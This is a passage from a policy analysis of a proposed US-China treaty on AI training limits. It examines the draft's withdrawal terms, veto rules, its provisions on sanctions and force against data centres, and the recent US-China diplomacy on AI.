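The condition exists because notice alone would give little protection. A state that kept 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours after leaving. Scher and colleagues also point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger barriers that negotiators might add. Each power could install switches that permanently disable the other's chips, or both could keep important AI infrastructure in third countries that would confiscate it if either withdrew.

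A government could fairly call this a very limited right to leave, because it could resign from the organisation but would not recover its freedom to build AI. Article XV also leaves open whether the United States or China would keep its Council seat during the notice period. If either kept its seat, it could veto arrangements for taking control of its own chips.

Whether a treaty should require a departing state to surrender its chips depends on the treaty's purpose. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, letting a state leave with its chips would defeat the ban. A treaty that only required states to declare large runs could omit the requirement, because the other states would lose information when a state left, but leaving would not by itself release that state from a ban.

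### The leader gives up its lead

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Mahmood cites estimates that American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead. He writes that American hawks want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating, hoping that China would then accept a deal to avoid a worse one later.

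The concession is only partial. Because the draft leaves existing models in use, the United States would keep its better models and about seven times as many H100-equivalents as China to run them on. It would lose the chance to widen the gap by training larger models. The value of that chance depends on whether the leading country could control the systems it built. An official who expects American companies to solve that problem will see the lead as a decisive military advantage, while someone who accepts MIRI's account of the danger will expect the winning country's people to die along with everyone else.

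Waiting for a larger lead also has risks. Scher and colleagues warn that more chips will spread in the meantime and that governments may start building large secret facilities, which they think probably did not exist in 2025. During the 1946 talks, the United States had the largest possible lead, a monopoly on the bomb, yet the Soviet Union refused the terms and built its own. This is only one case, but it suggests that a weaker state may respond to a large lead by trying harder to catch up.

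A more general argument against restraint comes from history. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They think it is too early to tell whether a non-proliferation treaty, verified limits or an international monopoly would be most feasible for AI, and they warn that some problems with verified limits may have no technical solution.

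The agreements that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents come closest to being counter-examples. Scher and colleagues present them as evidence that such mechanisms are feasible, but do not claim that they would work for AI. The last column of the table below suggests why none of the agreements clearly refutes the finding.

| Agreement | What the powers limited | What remained available |
|---|---|---|
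| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Battleships and other capital ships | Cruisers, submarines and land-based aircraft |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Defences against long-range missiles | Deterrence through nuclear retaliation |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller tests and more accurate missiles |
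| START I (1991) | Long-range nuclear weapons | Thousands of remaining warheads |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons (1995) | Lasers designed to blind people | Almost any other weapon |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is probably the best of these counter-examples, since it limited the only weapons that could shoot down a missile on its way to a city. But the defences of the time worked poorly, and retaliation gave both sides another way to deter an attack. The United States withdrew in 2002, when it wanted wider defences. The 1996 test ban also fits the pattern, because computers such as El Capitan now do some of the work of explosive tests.

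Armed forces would have partial substitutes for larger AI models, such as fine-tuned versions of existing ones. These might satisfy a general who wants help with logistics or intelligence reports, but not one who expects the next generation of models to decide wars. The Oxford finding is therefore a strong reason to doubt that states will agree to a low limit, though it does not show that they would be wrong to agree.

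Mahmood adds that strategic arms treaties have worked between equals, or where the weaker side accepted a poor deal because it could not win the competition. Japan accepted such a deal in the naval treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, but it later abandoned the treaty. An AI treaty that fixed a similar imbalance might not last either.

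### The laggard is locked in

The MIRI draft sets the same training limit for everyone, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons. But equal limits on new training would preserve existing differences in chips and models. The draft also restricts research into more efficient chips and lets the Council cap chip production, so China could not easily catch up by making better or more chips. China might accept this if it thought it would otherwise fall further behind, or if it feared losing control of AI more than it resented being behind.

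Smaller states would be worse off because they would have no vote. Under Article III, the Council appoints the agency's head, controls its budget and decides overall policy. Other governments may join some debates, but only by invitation.

Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council members agree on it, and other parties can only make recommendations. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment binds only the states that accept it unless the treaty provides otherwise, as this one does. India could therefore join a treaty that limited training and later be bound by one that banned its existing military models. It could leave only by giving up its covered chip clusters.

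In return, Article I lets members own and operate AI chips under supervision and denies chips to non-members. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits, access to AI infrastructure and pooled resources for countries that forgo their own programmes. The right to hold chips is an odd incentive, however, because most governments can already buy them without foreign inspection. The treaty would take that freedom away and return part of it to states that joined.

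The United States currently offers states a more attractive deal than membership in the agency. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), the White House science adviser promised American help with "sovereign infrastructure, sovereign data, sovereign models". Partner countries would own what American companies built for them. A state that could get this help without inspections would have little reason to join, so the United States would have to stop offering it to non-members.

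The complaint of smaller states is justified as the draft stands, but a drafter could meet much of it without weakening the limits. Amendments that add duties could bind only the states that ratify them, with a narrow exception for amendments that lower the training thresholds. Regional groups could hold rotating Council seats with votes on budgets and appointments but no veto. Guaranteed computing time for medicine or agriculture would be worth more to a poor country than a right to buy chips it cannot afford.

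### Outsiders stay free

A state that refused to join would not have accepted any limit on its army. Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. Their proposal would deny outsiders chips and chip-making equipment, then use sanctions and, in extreme cases, force.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that such denial will fail. An export cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Nuclear programmes need enriched uranium or plutonium, and AI has no equivalent. Smugglers already move advanced chips, Chinese companies may eventually make comparable ones, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The article adds that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic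 position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. An outsider could therefore gain from moderately better models without coming near superintelligence.

These arguments are more persuasive over ten years than over two. Since 2022, about 82% of the AI computing capacity sold has gone to the United States and China, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. If both countries and the main chip manufacturing countries cooperated, an outsider would struggle to build a frontier-scale cluster soon. But the computation needed for a given capability is expected to fall, which would weaken the embargo each year unless the treaty's research restrictions worked.

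Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it could not easily sign the agreement as a party because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Inspecting chip factories would be more sensitive if the inspectors included Chinese officials. Taiwan would probably want to exclude them, while Beijing would want some other assurance that the factories were not supplying secret American projects.

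### Foreign officials with a veto over national defence

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China two kinds of veto. On the Executive Council, either can block a common decision or overrule the technical body. This protects both governments from being outvoted, as Moscow feared it would be in 1946. The veto over training under Article IV is much more intrusive, because the approval rule for monitored training runs lets an inspector from either country stop the other's defence project.

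Each inspector can refuse or demand changes, and Article IV does not limit the grounds for doing so. China could block a missile-defence model because it would be useful for missile defence, even if it posed no risk of superintelligence. Fear of retaliation would discourage this, but it could also lead each side to hold up the other's projects to gain concessions elsewhere.

This objection succeeds against the approval rule but not against the ban. The ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP applies equally to both countries and leaves inspectors no discretion. Below that level, the treaty could let inspectors refuse a run only for stated technical reasons, such as an unapproved training method or a false estimate of the computation. A small panel with a neutral chair could settle disagreements within a fixed number of days. If the treaty only required large runs to be declared, inspectors would need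 no power to stop them.

Another drawback of the Council veto is that it protects violators as well as states in the minority. Under Article XI, the Council can require extra monitoring, make a state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. But it must first determine by consensus that a violation occurred. If China discovered a secret American training run, the United States could veto the finding. China would then have to tolerate the run or act on its own under Article XII.

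### Sanctions, force and the charge of legitimising attack

Article XII lets any party act against a state or group when there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The target may be a member, a former member or a country that never joined. Except in emergencies, the party should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre.

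Under the article, an attack must be necessary and proportionate, and may not serve as a pretext for changing a government or taking territory. The attacker must publicly state the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It must stop once the agency certifies that the dangerous work has ended. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack.

The obvious objection is that Article XII gives powerful states a legal excuse to bomb weaker ones. It invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers would extend that right to an imminent attack, but training a model is not an armed attack, and its developer may intend no harm. The Charter also prevails over other treaties when they conflict, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined it. Members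 might argue that they had consented in advance to attacks on one another's data centres, but they could not consent on behalf of Brazil or Iran if those countries stayed out.

MIRI replies that states which understood the danger might attack anyway, and that the agreement gives them alternatives such as inspections, dispute resolution and an orderly way to leave. Scher and colleagues add that an explicit clause deters violations and lets the treaty limit the use of force. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, which the United States and Israel reportedly carried out, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases support the claim that states sometimes use force against dangerous technology without a treaty's permission, but they do not establish that doing so is lawful or that permission would make it rarer.

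The restraints also do little to protect a small country from the United States or China. The Council can find an attack unjustified only by consensus, so either could veto a finding against itself. Under the presumption in Article II, evidence of an unauthorised run above the limit may be enough to show an aim of building superintelligence. A small country whose army trained an oversized translation model could therefore face a strike and have no effective way to get the strike condemned. Between the two powers, the promise not to retaliate is hard to believe, because a nuclear-armed state whose data centre had just exploded might not accept that the attack was "measured".

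Drafters could keep the restraints and remove the permission:

> Nothing in this Treaty authorises the use of force. A Party that uses force against AI facilities shall publish its evidence, targets and conditions for stopping, and submit its action to review by uninvolved Parties.

This would leave existing law on self-defence unchanged. It would lose some of the deterrence that Scher and colleagues want, because the treaty would no longer spell out rivals' threats to a state planning a secret project. But that state would know of the threats anyway, and other governments would find the clause considerably easier to sign.

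### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

The United States rejected international control during a Security Council debate in September 2025. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, the US representative, whom Axios (2025) identifies as Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He also called "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress, rejecting the MIRI draft's premise as well as its institutions. In India the following February, Kratsios repeated that the administration totally rejects global governance of AI and argued that rules should be local because countries' needs differ.

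China took nearly the opposite position in the same debate. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), Ma called for consensus on global governance, with the United Nations as its main channel, and for opposition to "unilateralism and protectionism". These words commit China to very little. Ma also called for "peaceful utilization", but the statement doesn't mention inspections or limits on training.

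A council of just the United States and China would fit Beijing's stated position less well than a UN agency would, but it would fit Washington's better, because neither the General Assembly nor a majority of other states could direct it. Both governments would still have to admit foreign inspectors to military sites, which neither has publicly offered to do.

The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At a summit that month, the two leaders agreed to create a line of communication on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In China's official account, as described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), President Xi told Trump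 that the two sides can continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish such guardrails and discussed superintelligence, and that Washington had tightened restrictions on chip exports just before the meeting. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. Even a detailed version would govern only how armed forces use AI, so an army could keep a person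 in charge of every strike and still train a model of any size.

The White House accord of September 2026 does not cover government training either. Mascellino describes commitments by the signatory companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mahmood adds that external audits would cover models during training as well as after release, so the accord could apply to a commercial model that the Pentagon later buys. Neither account mentions a duty for the Pentagon or a national laboratory that trains its own models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms for companies as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

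These steps overlap with the beginning of one hypothetical path that Scher and colleagues sketch from today's politics to a full treaty. In the first stage, the two leaders declare certain uses of AI off limits and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. In the second, they set up secure channels and notify each other before major training runs and deployments. In the third, they negotiate limits and test verification, and in the fourth, the full agreement takes effect. At each stage, a government can stop if its rival does not reciprocate.

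The safety channel belongs to the second stage, and the understanding on human control resembles part of the first. Advance notice of training runs would be much harder, because it would be the first step to require the Pentagon and the Chinese armed forces to disclose their own projects. Governments could start with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and require only the date and size of each run. They would not have to accept a foreign veto or surrender chips. If either government exempted its military from even that notice, its rival would have little reason to expect it to accept inspections later.
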